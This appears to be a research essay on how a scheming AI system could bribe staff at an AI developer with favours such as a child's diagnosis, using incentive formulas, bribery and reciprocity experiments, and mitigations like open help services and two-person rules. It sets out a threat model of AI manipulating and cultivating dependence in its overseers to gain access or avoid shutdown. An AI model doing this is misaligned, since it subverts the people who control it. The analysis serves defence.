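An insider who can't judge the work takes a risk by signing it. For one project in the index, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was meant to show was crude and misshapen. Asking a second AI to check might not help. The Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge that accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.25 per cent.

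### Software

Many people who work at an AI developer have an idea for an app or a company but no time to build it. An AI system could write the code, test it, fix the bugs and design the web page. The insider would still have to choose what to build, pay for hosting and find customers. Finished code has some market value, but the insider gains little if nobody wants the product.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures how large a software task a model can finish. It has skilled professionals do most of the tasks and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time. A model's time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50 per cent. It measures task difficulty rather than how long the AI works, and AI agents are usually several times faster than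 people on the tasks they complete.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts METR's corrected figure for Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours and the recent doubling time at around 129 days. Newer models have overtaken Opus 4.6, but it's unclear by how much, because METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Twelve hours is therefore a cautious estimate of the length of task the best systems can now complete about half the time.

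Freelance rates can be used to estimate what those hours are worth. Suppose an insider wants customer accounts and payments added to a small web app, which would take a professional 12 hours. The median project in the Remote Labor Index takes about 11.5 hours and is worth $200, according to Scale AI, which helped create the index. That is about $17 an hour. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* gives the totals as more than 6,000 hours and $140,000 for 240 projects, or about $23 an hour. At those rates the job is worth between $210 and $280. An experienced American contractor at $100 an hour would charge $1,200. If the first version of a start-up's product takes ten such jobs, it would cost between $2,100 and $12,000.

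The AI's labour costs money. The Center for AI Safety allowed its agents up to $50 of computing per project, or $150 for Fable 5. The higher limit isn't far below the $200 that a client pays for the median project. But when an insider uses an internal model at work, the employer pays for the computing.

These figures probably overstate what the models can do. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score most of them, while a real product has vague requirements and customers who change their minds. METR found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole. Metavert adds that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16 per cent of apparent successes as illegitimate. Task length is also a poor guide outside programming. In the Remote Labor Index, agents did no worse on projects that take people longer, so a 12-hour horizon in software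 doesn't mean that a model can make a promotional video for a start-up that would take a person 12 hours.

Insiders at an AI developer can judge software better than a legal opinion because a programmer can run and read the code, though a security hole may still go unnoticed for months. Many could also have written the software themselves, so the gift saves them a few weekends of work. The product will need repairs and new features, and an owner who doesn't understand the code will need help with them. But the insider owns the code, so that help can come from a public model or a hired programmer.

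The table compares the four kinds of help. The software prices come from the calculation above, and the others are rough American ones.

| Kind of help | Market price | Speed of benefit | Need for continued help | How easily the insider can check quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $1,000–$2,000 for a plan, or about 1 per cent of assets a year; inside information has no lawful price | Days or weeks for a tip, years for a plan | Low | Easy for a plan, nearly impossible for a forecast; inside information proves right or wrong when the news comes out |
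| Legal | $500–$1,500 for a contract review; tens of thousands of dollars for a contested custody case | Minutes for a contract, months for a dispute | Low for a single document, high during a long case | Hard without a lawyer |
| Career | A few hundred dollars for a CV; $100–$300 an hour for coaching; about $200 for a median freelance project | Weeks or months for a new job, the same day for borrowed work | Low for an application, high and rising for borrowed work | Fairly easy in the insider's own field, hard outside it |
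| Software | $210–$1,200 for a 12-hour job; $2,100–$12,000 for a first product | Hours or days for the code, months for any income | Moderate, for repairs and new features | Fairly easy for a programmer, except for hidden flaws |

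## How tempting the help is compared with cash

An insider may find a legal opinion worth $1,500 more or less tempting than $1,500 in cash. She might be able to get the opinion elsewhere, which makes the offer less tempting, but she may also run less risk by accepting it and feel less guilty. A simple formula can combine these effects. It assumes that she weighs gains against losses, which people don't always do when they face a bribe, but it shows which quantities matter and which of them her employer can change.

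### The formula

Suppose a stranger offers the engineer a sum of money, M, for approving an access request she should refuse. By her own estimate, there is a chance p that her employer will find out. If that happens she loses L, which covers her job, her unvested shares, her future earnings and perhaps her liberty. The bribe also troubles her conscience, and m is the sum that would just make up for this discomfort. She accepts if

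M > p × L + m

If the stranger offers help instead, V − B replaces M. V is what the help is worth to her. B is the value of her best legitimate alternative, meaning the best help she could get openly, from a public AI model, a professional or her employer. Only the difference counts, because she has no reason to break a rule for something she can get anyway. The chance of discovery and the moral discomfort may also change, so they become p′ and m′. She accepts the help if

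V − B > p′ × L + m′

All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Cash | Help |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of discovery | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Loss after discovery | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Expected loss | $400,000 | $100,000 |
| Moral discomfort | $100,000 | $40,000 |
| Value the offer must exceed | $500,000 | $140,000 |

The formula also gives the cash equivalent of the help, which is the sum of money that would tempt her exactly as much:

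M = (V − B) + (p − p′) × L + (m − m′)

With these numbers, the cash equivalent is the net value of the help plus $360,000, so help with a net value of $200,000 would tempt her as much as a bribe of $560,000. Lower risk accounts for $300,000 of the added $360,000, and lower discomfort accounts for the other $60,000.

A good alternative can remove this advantage. If a public model would give her half the benefit, the net value of the help is half of V, so V must exceed $280,000. If it would give her 90 per cent, V must exceed $1.4 million, and at 99 per cent, $14 million. At 100 per cent, the net value is zero however large V is.

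Few professional services are worth close to $1.4 million. Even the first version of a start-up's product costs perhaps $12,000. A diagnosis for a sick child can be worth that much to the engineer even though she couldn't pay it, because V is the sum she would have to receive to go without the diagnosis, and many parents would refuse any sum.

How much the help must be worth also depends on what she would have to do in return. If she skipped a few routine questions, she might get a reprimand, which she considers as bad as losing $20,000. If she puts the chance of discovery at 5 per cent and her discomfort at $200, any help with a net value above $1,200 would be enough. A contract review might be enough, provided she couldn't get one elsewhere.

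The formula fits an open bargain, in which the engineer gets the help only if she approves the request. But in her case the diagnosis came a month before the request, so she can't lose it by refusing. A favour that comes first can influence her only if she feels she owes something in return or hopes for more help later.

### Gifts against cash

The best-known evidence that gifts can work better than money comes from an experiment in a university library, reported in *The Currency of Reciprocity* (Kube, Maréchal and Puppe, 2011). The researchers hired people to catalogue books for three hours at €12 an hour, without telling them they were being studied. Some workers got an unexpected €7 on top of their wages, and others got a gift-wrapped thermos flask worth €7. Those given the extra cash entered 5 per cent more characters than those given nothing extra, a difference that could easily be chance.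 Those given the flask entered 25 per cent more. When the researchers left the price tag on the flask, the increase was 21 per cent, so the workers weren't simply overestimating what it cost.

Given a choice between the flask and cash, 18 of 22 workers took the cash, as did 159 of 172 people in a separate laboratory test. Yet the workers who had the choice were about as productive as those who were just given a flask. Productivity rose most, by 29 per cent, when the employer folded a €5 note into the shape of a shirt and glued it to a card with a €2 coin. Kube and colleagues suggest that the workers were responding to the time and effort behind the gift.

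When people compare offers, most take money over an object of the same price, so in the formula a €7 flask has a V of less than €7. Things an insider could buy herself would therefore usually tempt her less than their price in cash. The extra typing, by contrast, reflects reciprocity, the tendency to return a favour even without any agreement, which the formula leaves out. Reciprocity would matter more for help that arrives unasked, long before any request.

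The extra effort has proved hard to reproduce. For *Estimating Social Preferences and Gift Exchange at Work*, DellaVigna, List and colleagues (2021) had 446 workers prepare mailings, mostly for charities. Towards the end, some got a pay rise and others a gift-wrapped thermos worth $14. Neither had a significant effect on how many envelopes they filled. Output on this task barely responds to any incentive, which may partly explain the result. Even an extra 20 cents per envelope raised it by only 12 per cent. But such a small response to money also makes the 25 per cent increase in the German library look suspiciously large, and only 15 workers there got the flask without a price tag.

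In a second experiment, DellaVigna and colleagues paid 300 people $60 for two hours of data entry, then asked whether they would stay for up to another hour without pay. People who had received no gift stayed 2.5 minutes on average. A $15 cash gift added 5.6 minutes, and a $15 thermos added 4.2, or 6.6 if workers got it at the start. This measure was more responsive to gifts, but the differences between the gifts were well within the margin of error, so the experiment showed no advantage for objects over cash.

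Ordinary pay worked much better than the gifts. At 25 cents a minute, people stayed 15.6 minutes, which cost the employer about $3.90 per person. The gifts cost nearly four times as much and yielded at most about half as much extra time. Paying an insider for a particular action would therefore work better than giving a gift, if payment were as safe and as easy on the insider's conscience.

Both teams measured extra honest work, such as typing faster for a generous employer, which doesn't break any duty. If the giver's effort is what makes a gift powerful, an AI system is also at a disadvantage, because a diagnosis that takes it a few seconds doesn't look like much of a sacrifice.

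### Whether help feels less like a bribe

In the example, moral discomfort falls from $100,000 for cash to $40,000 for help. Arntz and Bahník (2025), in *Factors influencing the perception of transactions as gifts or bribes*, tested whether the form of a gift makes this kind of difference. They showed 521 Americans eight situations in which someone gives a present to a person with power over them. In one, a sports club thanks a referee who will oversee more of its games next season. Each participant saw a random version of each story. The referee, for example, got either cash or a travel voucher, worth $1,000 or $10,000, from a friend or from someone he knew only through work. Participants rated each gift from 1 (definitely not a bribe) to 6 (definitely a bribe).

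Non-cash presents scored 0.29 points lower than cash (95 per cent confidence interval 0.12 to 0.46). Making the present ten times as valuable raised the score by 0.27, so giving an object instead of cash roughly offset a tenfold increase in value. The relationship had a somewhat larger effect, with the score 0.43 points higher if the two people had only a professional connection.

These presents had an average rating of 4.7, between "probably a bribe" and "most likely a bribe". Presents in kind still averaged about 4.6, so the drop of 0.29 points leaves them looking like bribes. The drop is only about 6 per cent of the scale's full range. Points on the scale can't be converted into dollars of discomfort, but if the engineer's discomfort fell by 6 per cent instead of 60, help would need a net value of about $194,000 instead of $140,000. That is still far below the $500,000 for cash, because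 most of the gap in the example comes from the lower risk.

The presents that Arntz and Bahník used included watches, paintings and holidays, all with a stated price. Help such as a suggestion about a blood test has no price and looks much less like a payment, so the effect could be larger. The participants were also judging other people, and someone who wants the holiday themselves may be more lenient.

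Disguising an exchange can soften people's judgement too, according to Schilke and Rossman's *It's Only Wrong If It's Transactional* (2018). They ran four experiments on deals that people disapprove of, such as bribery and paying a mother for her baby. In one scenario, described in The Society Pages' *what gifts can buy* (2019), a couple who want to adopt a new mother's baby spend $10,000 in one of three ways: paying her directly, covering the medical costs of the birth or buying her car for several times its value. Participants disapproved most of the direct payment.

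Schilke and Rossman give three reasons for the difference: the disguise hides the parties' intentions, makes the exchange less explicit, and makes it look like common practice. All three would apply to the engineer. She can't tell whether the system had a motive for naming the disease. A month passes before it asks for anything, and it never mentions the diagnosis again. Asking an AI about a sick child is also common practice. She may not feel she has taken a bribe, in which case her moral discomfort could be close to zero. Her discomfort could rise later, when the system asks for access it doesn't need and she wonders why.

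People's willingness to disguise a bribe also depends on what they believe about the recipient. In Schilke and Rossman's *Honor among Crooks* (2024), participants played a property developer who needed a zoning exception from a building inspector whose pickup truck had just broken down. They could buy him a new truck, bribe him openly or do nothing. *Trust in the shadows*, Schilke's account of the research, reports that the 1,276 participants were more likely to buy the truck if they had heard that the inspector was loyal, but less likely if they trusted him because he was ethical. The participants were giving a bribe, whereas the engineer would be receiving one, but if the result carries over, an AI system that seems personally devoted to her would be more dangerous than one she considers scrupulously honest.

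### What corrupt insiders cost

Criminals already advertise for insiders, and their prices provide a rough check on the $500,000 in the example. The security company Check Point collected such advertisements from darknet forums, and its post *Cyber Criminals Are Recruiting Insiders in Banks, Telecoms, and Tech* gives these figures.

| What the criminals want | Advertised payment |
|---|---|
| One-time access or specific information, for example from a cryptocurrency exchange | $3,000–$15,000 |
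| Help from an employee of a cloud provider | Up to $10,000 |
| A SIM swap, which redirects a victim's text messages | $10,000–$15,000 |
| Customs checks or interference with a shipment | $500–$5,000 |
| Continuing help from a Russian tax office | $1,000 a week |

One advertisement urged employees to escape "the endless work cycle" and promised a five- or six-figure sum. In *Insiders Become Prime Targets for Cybercriminals*, Underhill (2025) calls many of the payouts relatively modest. ITPro's *The easiest way into a company isn't always through a vulnerability anymore* reports similar prices from research by the security firm TrendAI. Lifting a ban on a social media account costs $1,000 to $7,000, and one buyer offered $1,000 a day for a FedEx employee who could upload tracking information.

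An insider with $2 million to lose who accepts $15,000 must think the chance of discovery is below 0.75 per cent, even if she has no qualms. More probably, the people who answer these advertisements have much less to lose, or never do the calculation. An engineer with valuable unvested shares at an AI developer would presumably cost far more to bribe than a clerk at a shipping company. The figures are also only offers, which criminals may not honour.

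Still, a recruiter who advertises to thousands of people needs only one reply, and an AI system that works with thousands of operators would need only one of them to give way, so the most easily tempted person matters more than the typical one. If that operator would act for $10,000 in cash, and help is easier to accept than cash by the same ratio as in the example, help with a net value of $2,800 would be enough. If a public model already offered 90 per cent of the benefit, the help would have to be worth $28,000 in total, and a contested custody case can cost that much.

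The engineer holds the kind of job that criminals value most. According to TrendAI's *What Cybercriminals Look For in Corporate Insiders*, criminals look for people who can approve transactions, restore accounts and bypass controls, because an outsider can't do these things convincingly. TrendAI expects demand for employees of AI companies to grow as those companies accumulate model weights and training data.

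TrendAI describes payments including fixed fees, profit shares and referral bonuses. Money suits a recruiter who advertises to strangers, since everyone can use it. An AI system that talks to an operator every day could learn that person's particular needs.

Cash may also be harder to trace than the example assumes. Check Point reports widespread use of anonymous cryptocurrency payments, which don't pass through a bank account until the insider converts them. If paying this way cut the chance of discovery from 0.20 to 0.10, a bribe of just over $300,000 would be enough, and help would lose more than half its advantage.

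Accepting help could be riskier than the example assumes. If the engineer thinks somebody reads the recordings of her sessions and would understand them, she might put the chance of discovery at 0.23. Help would then need a net value of $500,000, the same as cash.

ITPro reports that TrendAI recommends a two-person rule for high-risk transactions. Such a rule would also make insiders harder to recruit, because a criminal would have to pay two people and an AI system would have to find a second approver with a problem that it can solve and others can't.

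### The $20 objection

The obvious objection is that anyone can buy help from an AI for about $20 a month. If a public model would suggest the same blood test, the engineer has no reason to risk her career for it. In the formula, B is then nearly as large as V, so the inducement is worth almost nothing.

This is right about most everyday help. An internal model could hardly draft a covering letter well enough to tempt anyone.

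But the best models are not for sale. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who said that both companies have unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones. An Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years. Staff at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If they do, the people who guard these systems will have access to help that outsiders cannot buy, and the gap between internal and public models may never close.

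The gap between internal and public models varies. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported on an internal model that Anthropic used heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. The company described a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, but a smaller jump than the one between two of its models earlier in the year. If, with a gap of this size, a public model still gave the engineer 95 per cent of the benefit, the help would have to be worth more than $2.8 million to her.

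A model that is far ahead in mathematics may also be only a little better at private problems. A proof depends almost entirely on reasoning, but a diagnosis also depends on test results, and a custody case on what a judge thinks of the parents. If a diagnosis requires a scan that no one has ordered, a stronger model may suggest the same scan as a weaker one. The answer to the objection therefore fails when the internal model is only slightly better, when the problem doesn't need the extra ability, or when the insider can wait for a public model to catch up. The owner of an unfinished app can wait six months, but the parent of a child who is getting worse can't. The answer also fails for a data centre guard who never uses the internal model.

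In some cases the objection fails even if the public model is just as good. A public model can't ghostwrite the engineer's monthly security analysis if the files are confidential. A stock tip based on inside information has no legitimate alternative, so B is zero. The engineer may also not know what the public model can do. If the internal model names the disease first, she has little reason to ask another one, and she may go on believing that only this system could have helped her son.

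### Supplying the help openly

The formula implies that raising B is a remedy. If the engineer's employer openly offers her the same help, V − B falls to zero, and the system has nothing left to trade. She could take her son's records to a service the company runs for all its staff, without owing the system anything.

The last few percentage points matter most. If she can get 50 per cent of the benefit openly, the required value of the help is $280,000. At 90 per cent it is $1.4 million, and at 99 per cent it is $14 million. But when a child's life is at stake, even 1 per cent of the benefit may be worth more than $140,000 to a parent. An employer that can't cover everything should therefore start with serious illness, where even a small remaining advantage is tempting, and leave help with covering letters to public chatbots.

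The cheapest way for employers to offer similar help is to pay for good public models and encourage staff to try them first. This also corrects the mistaken belief that only the internal model can help. Many employers already pay outside firms for confidential counselling and for legal or financial advice, and they could add specialist second opinions. But these alternatives won't match the internal model's help if it really is much better, which is the case that matters most.

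To close this gap, the employer would have to offer the internal model itself. The computing looks affordable: if 2,000 insiders each used $100 of it a month, it would cost $2.4 million a year. Security is the bigger problem. Every insider would have a reason to tell the system about their illnesses, debts and divorces, and the system could still win their gratitude. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and a help service would put a model its developer doesn't fully trust in contact with more people, at more vulnerable moments.

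A small team acting as a go-between would reduce this risk. It could remove names from employees' questions, put the questions to the internal model, and have a doctor or lawyer check the answers before passing them on. The model couldn't identify the employees it had helped, so it would struggle to choose the right person to ask for a favour. The employee would thank the team and the company. The service would be slower than a private chat, and a rare disease or an unusual family dispute might still identify the person who asked.

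Staff would also have to trust the service. The engineer may not want her employer to know that her son is ill, especially if she fears that someone will treat his illness as a sign that she is easy to corrupt. She might then keep asking the system in private. An outside provider with a duty of confidentiality would help, but it would need to use the internal model, which again widens access to it. The employer or the provider might also be liable for bad medical or legal advice.

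Finally, no employer can match some favours an AI could offer, such as passing on inside information about a merger or secretly writing the engineer's analysis so that she gets the credit. The employer can let staff use AI openly for such work, but her manager would then be less impressed by the analysis.

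## Whether people return favours to a machine

A diagnosis that came with no conditions can still sway the engineer, either through reciprocity or because she expects to need more help. She may never consciously decide to return the favour. Both motives fit into the earlier formula. She approves the request if

G + F > p′ × L + m′

G is the sum that would just make up for the discomfort of refusing a helper she feels she owes. F is the value of the future help she fears losing if she refuses. The right-hand side is still her expected loss plus her moral discomfort. In the invented example, that total was $140,000 for approving the request and $1,200 for skipping a few routine questions. Experiments can't measure G in dollars, but they give some idea of when it is above zero and what makes it larger.

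### Gifts between people

The engineer makes decisions for her employer, who bears most of the harm if she makes a bad one. *You Owe Me* (Malmendier and Schmidt, 2012) recreated this position in a laboratory in Munich. Students played decision makers who bought one of two products for a "client", another student. Each product was a lottery with two equally likely payouts. The decision maker got a fixed wage of 20 tokens a round, whichever product she bought. Before she chose, one of the two producers could keep a token or pass it to her, in which case she received two. The researchers reshuffled the anonymous players after every round, and producers never learned which product she had picked, so she had no reason to hope for another gift.

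The table shows how often decision makers bought from the producer who was able to give the gift.

| That producer's product | Gift given | No gifts possible | Gift withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rounds | 67.9% | 34.2% | 21.2% |
| Better by 2 tokens on average | 92.8% | 91.7% | 55.6% |
| Equal on average | 85.3% | 41.7% | 26.2% |
| Worse by 2 tokens | 47.1% | Under 10% | Almost never |
| Worse by 6 tokens | 48.6% | Under 10% | Almost never |

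A gift of two tokens led almost half the decision makers to pick a product that cost their client six. Nearly all of them strongly agreed that the producer had wanted to influence them, and 62.5 per cent admitted that the gift had strongly affected their decisions. Warning the engineer that the system may have a motive for its kindness therefore might not cancel their sense of debt. Telling the client everything made no difference. Tripling the gift reduced the share who favoured the giver from 68 to 50 per cent, perhaps because people expect a producer to hand over a gift that does so much good and give less credit for it.

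Decision makers favoured the giver much more when spending a client's money than when spending their own. When they bought for themselves, a gift still raised the giver's share from 34.2 to 54.8 per cent. Some would give up two tokens to favour the giver, but fewer than 5 per cent bought the giver's product when it cost them six. An engineer who approves a bad request also expects someone else to bear the loss, unless she thinks she will be caught, so her personal risk may restrain her more than her concern for the company.

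These effects are far larger than the gains in typing and envelope-filling that gifts produced in the workplace experiments. One likely reason is that extra work takes effort, whereas buying the other product took none. Approving an access request also takes little effort.

The working paper covered 356 students and the published version covered 740, according to *You owe me* (2017), a summary by the American Economic Association. The students earned about €12.50 each and faced no penalty for failing their clients. The experiment shows that a gift can bias a decision when bias carries no penalty, but it doesn't show how much of the effect would remain if someone's career were at risk.

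### Doctors and free meals

Doctors also choose on behalf of others, and they have more at stake. In *Pharmaceutical industry-sponsored meals and physician prescribing patterns for medicare beneficiaries* (2016), DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues matched the prescriptions of 279,669 American doctors with records of payments from drug companies. Meals made up 95 per cent of the payments and cost less than $20 on average. Doctors who had accepted a single meal promoting a drug had higher odds of prescribing that drug instead of its competitors. The odds were higher by 18 per cent for the cholesterol drug rosuvastatin, 52 and 70 per cent for two blood-pressure drugs, and 118 per cent for the antidepressant desvenlafaxine.

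Desvenlafaxine made up only 0.6 per cent of prescriptions in its class, so raising the odds by 118 per cent would bring its share to only about 1.3 per cent. Doctors who had more meals, or more expensive ones, prescribed more of the promoted drug, which conflicts with the weaker response to large gifts in Munich.

DeJong and colleagues stress that they found an association, not a cause. Companies may invite doctors who already like the drug, and the meal usually comes with a sales talk that could persuade a doctor by itself. The timing doesn't show whether the meals changed prescribing, because they took place between August and December 2013 while the prescription data covered the whole year, so some prescriptions came before the meal. A hospital ban on gifts would be a better test, because individual doctors don't choose it. Of the ten studies of pain prescribing in *Associations between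 pharmaceutical industry interactions with physicians and chronic nonmalignant pain management*, only one looked at such restrictions.

Professionals may also underestimate how much gifts influence them. Malmendier and Schmidt cite a survey in which 39 per cent of trainee doctors thought drug companies' gifts affected their own prescribing, while 84 per cent thought they affected other doctors'. The Munich students judged themselves accurately, but they too believed others were more easily swayed. An engineer who thinks gifts could sway only her colleagues has little reason to ask someone else to handle the AI's request.

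### A computer that helped

Fogg and Nass (1997), in *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, tested whether people return favours to machines. A computer appeared to search the web for 76 people, and gave half of them very useful information and the other half mediocre information. The participants could then compare colours on a screen for as long as they liked, supposedly to help a computer build a palette that matched human vision. Half did this on the computer that had run the search, and half on an identical one.

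People who had received useful information made an average of 11.0 comparisons for the computer that had found it, against 5.9 for an identical computer. They also worked longer for it, 104 seconds against 60, and made fewer mistakes. The pattern reversed among people who had received poor information, who made more mistakes for the computer that had supplied it.

Since the two computers were identical, people must have credited the particular machine with the favour. It isn't obvious what would count as the same machine today. A developer may run thousands of copies of one model, and the copy that asks the engineer for access may have no record of her son's illness. She may still feel indebted to it if it has the same name and manner.

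The groups had about 19 people each, and the favour was less than a minute of extra work. The experiment shows that G can be above zero for a machine when the favour requires almost no effort.

### The robot that lost on purpose

Sandoval, Brandstetter and colleagues (2016) tested a situation closer to corruption in *Can a Robot Bribe a Human?* and got a very different result. Sixty people each played 20 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against Nao, a small humanoid robot, and won 50 cents per win. For half of them, the researchers programmed the robot to lose on purpose about five times. If it was about to win or draw, it changed its hand after seeing the participant's card. These participants earned 20 to 25 per cent more money as a result.

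The robot also spoke during the game. It told half the participants in each group directly, "I need your help later", and used a vaguer line with the others, such as "Enjoy the extra money". After the game it asked for help with a second task, describing black-and-white icons from a pile of 150. The researchers had designed the task to be dull, and participants could stop after any icon.

All but three of the 60 participants agreed to help. But those who had played the bribing robot described only 5.5 icons on average, compared with 10.1 among those who had played the honest one. The bribing robot still scored slightly higher for likeability (4.41 against 4.21). Liking a machine more evidently doesn't mean doing more for it, so a survey showing that operators are fond of an AI system would be weak evidence of what they would do for it.

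The average hides a split between the two ways of speaking.

| Icons described | Direct speech | Indirect speech |
|---|---|---|
| Robot lost on purpose | 3.7 | 7.2 |
| Robot played honestly | 13.0 | 7.0 |

The bribe reduced help when the robot had announced that it would want something later, but made almost no difference when the robot spoke more vaguely. This difference is based on about 15 people per cell, and the number of icons varied so much among those who met the honest robot that a few very patient participants could account for much of the gap.

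Few participants complained about the cheating. When the experimenter interviewed them, three mentioned odd behaviour, which they described as a malfunction. In the online questionnaire, 11 of the 30 who had met the bribing robot mentioned it. Five were confused, two thought it kind, two were disappointed and two felt they should return the help. None connected the robot's losses with its later request. Sandoval and colleagues suggest that some people may have kept quiet to keep the money. An employer may therefore learn more about an AI system's strange generosity by asking staff in writing than by talking to them.

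### Why the bribe backfired

People who thought the robot was broken had no reason to feel grateful. They may also have trusted it less, since earlier research had found that people cooperate less with a robot that seems faulty. A correct diagnosis wouldn't look like a fault, because the system is meant to answer questions.

Unclear intent offers another explanation. Sandoval and colleagues cite Lambsdorff and Frank's experiment, *Bribing versus gift giving* (2010), as showing that gifts are a poor way to bribe officials because the giver's intention isn't clear. A recipient who doesn't realise that a gift has a purpose may not think of repaying it. The Munich results fit this, since those recipients understood the purpose and did repay. But the table of icons fits it badly, because the robot did worst when it gave money and openly said it would need help. Perhaps people would have welcomed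 the money as a surprise but resented it once it felt like a debt.

The stakes were also tiny. Five deliberate losses were worth at most $2.50. The researchers paid everyone at least $5, the value of ten wins, and a player who wins a third of the rounds wins about seven. Much of the robot's gift therefore only brought people closer to a sum they would have received anyway. Anyone who knew this had little to be grateful for, and returning the favour meant several minutes of boredom.

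The study is very weak evidence about how people would respond to a modern conversational model. Nao had a few scripted lines and couldn't recognise hand gestures, so participants had to show it cards. Only a fifth of them had used a robot before, and some helped out of curiosity. The robot gave them coins by breaking the rules of a game, minutes before it asked for help. By contrast, an AI system that had spent weeks discussing a sick child with a parent would be giving something the parent needed and had asked for. The experiment does show that when people find a machine's favour strange, it can fail to make them more helpful, or make them less helpful.

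### Robots, chatbots and obligation

In games with repeated choices, people respond to how a machine treats them. In *Human–Robot Cooperation in Economic Games* (Hsieh, Chaudhury and Cross, 2023), 70 people each played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a palm-sized robot called Cozmo. In each round, both players chose whether to share coins or keep them. Keeping earned a player more whatever the other did, but both earned more if both shared than if both kept. Participants tended to copy the robot's last move, although its moves were random. They were generous to it only when their own scores were high, even though the researchers had told them that Cozmo's memory would be erased if it lost. *Reciprocity in Human-Robot Interaction* (Sandoval, Brandstetter and colleagues, 2016) found that people cooperated more with humans than with a robot overall, but reciprocated about equally with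 both.

People can copy a move because it is good strategy, without feeling any debt. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) distinguish strategy from felt debt in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*. Their review describes a "machine penalty", in which people often cooperate less with a partner they know to be artificial, are more willing to exploit it and feel less guilty about doing so. In one experiment they discuss, bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but lost this advantage once people knew they were bots. The engineer always knows she is dealing with a machine, so on this evidence G should be smaller for a diagnosis from an AI system than for the same diagnosis from a colleague.

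Research on chatbots suggests that people can feel some obligation to a machine. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026), people who planned their goals with a chatbot felt more answerable for their progress than people who filled in a questionnaire on similar topics. The difference was small to medium (0.43 standard deviations) and helped to explain why the chatbot's users made more progress. In interviews, a participant in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) thought they had hurt the AI's feelings and needed to "make up for it", and a 23-year-old man in *Digital Companionship* (2025) doubted that his chatbot was alive but said that deleting it would feel like "killing it".

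Some people are much more prone to such feelings than others, and a chatbot can find out who they are. The system in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* kept notes on its users, which the researchers later showed to them. One note described a user's guilt and sense of indebtedness after receiving favours, and advised the chatbot to gently question the idea that kindness creates a debt. A scheming system could use a note like this to pick out the operator most likely to feel obliged.

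Unrequested help can also put people off. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025) compared unrequested and requested help, from either ChatGPT or a colleague called Taylor, and concluded that unrequested help from AI can be threatening. The engineer brought up her son's illness herself, so she would probably welcome a suggestion about it more than unprompted advice about her marriage.

None of these chatbot studies tested whether someone would neglect a duty for a model that had helped them. They measured only feelings, or actions that harmed nobody else. In the Munich experiment, returning a favour could harm a third party, but the givers were human. Fogg and Nass used a machine as the giver, without a third party to harm. An experiment with both a current model as the giver and a third party who could be harmed would be cheap to run.

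### Gratitude and the fear of losing a helper

The clearest evidence that people will act for the sake of an AI model comes from users who didn't want to lose one. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI temporarily restored the old model for paying users, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026). That paper also quotes a researcher's warning that a model built for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its retirement. The users pressured OpenAI without any request from the model, so the example doesn't depend on GPT-4o having wanted to survive.

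*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) classified 1,482 posts from the protest. About 13 per cent mentioned practical dependence, such as work built around the model, and 27 per cent mentioned an emotional attachment. Both figures include the 6 per cent that mentioned both, so two-thirds mentioned neither. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) found that 11 per cent of roughly 57,000 posts concerned collective action, such as petitions. People who post about a model are not typical users, so these figures don't measure how common such loyalty is.

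Similar protests have followed other changes. OpenAI plans to retire ChatGPT's older voice modes on 11 December 2026, and a petition, *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026), objects that customers depend on one of them for practical tasks, work and education. In China, a ban on AI services that lead to emotional dependence took effect in July. Some users told Sixth Tone that they felt an "emotional void" (*China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners*, 2026).

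Most of this looks like fear of loss, which belongs in F, rather than the return of a favour. The engineer's gratitude for past help could survive even if she never needed the system again, whereas her fear of losing future help would vanish if another model could do the job as well. Flattery may add to that fear. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering model or a plainer one, and the flattering model reduced their prosocial intentions and made them more dependent.

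Suppose the system reviews the boy's symptoms every week, and the engineer values this at $50,000 more than her best legitimate alternative. If she thinks refusing the access request would raise the chance of losing the reviews by 10 percentage points, F is $5,000. That is more than enough to make her skip a few routine questions, but far too little to make her approve the request. If her employer asks her whether to switch the system off, however, her answer could decide whether the reviews continue, so F approaches $50,000. Arguing to keep the system breaks no rule, so she has almost no reason not to do it. Insiders who depend on a system may therefore be much more willing to defend it in meetings than to break a rule for it, and they may believe they are giving good technical advice.

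An employer can reduce F by promising that the help will continue from another source if it shuts the system down. This would not address gratitude, and a better remedy for that is to give the decision to somebody the system hasn't helped. In bribery experiments that Malmendier and Schmidt describe, rotating staff significantly reduced corruption. Rotation works less well when everyone uses the same system, because the engineer's replacement may have asked it about her own child.

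## What the record of espionage shows about favours and money

The experiments on gifts involved small favours and small risks, but in espionage cases people have risked prison or execution. A foreign intelligence service is an outside party that wants a trusted person's cooperation, may work for years to get it, and wants no visible trace of what it gives in return. A scheming AI system would be in much the same position.

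### Surgery, visas and four blue pills

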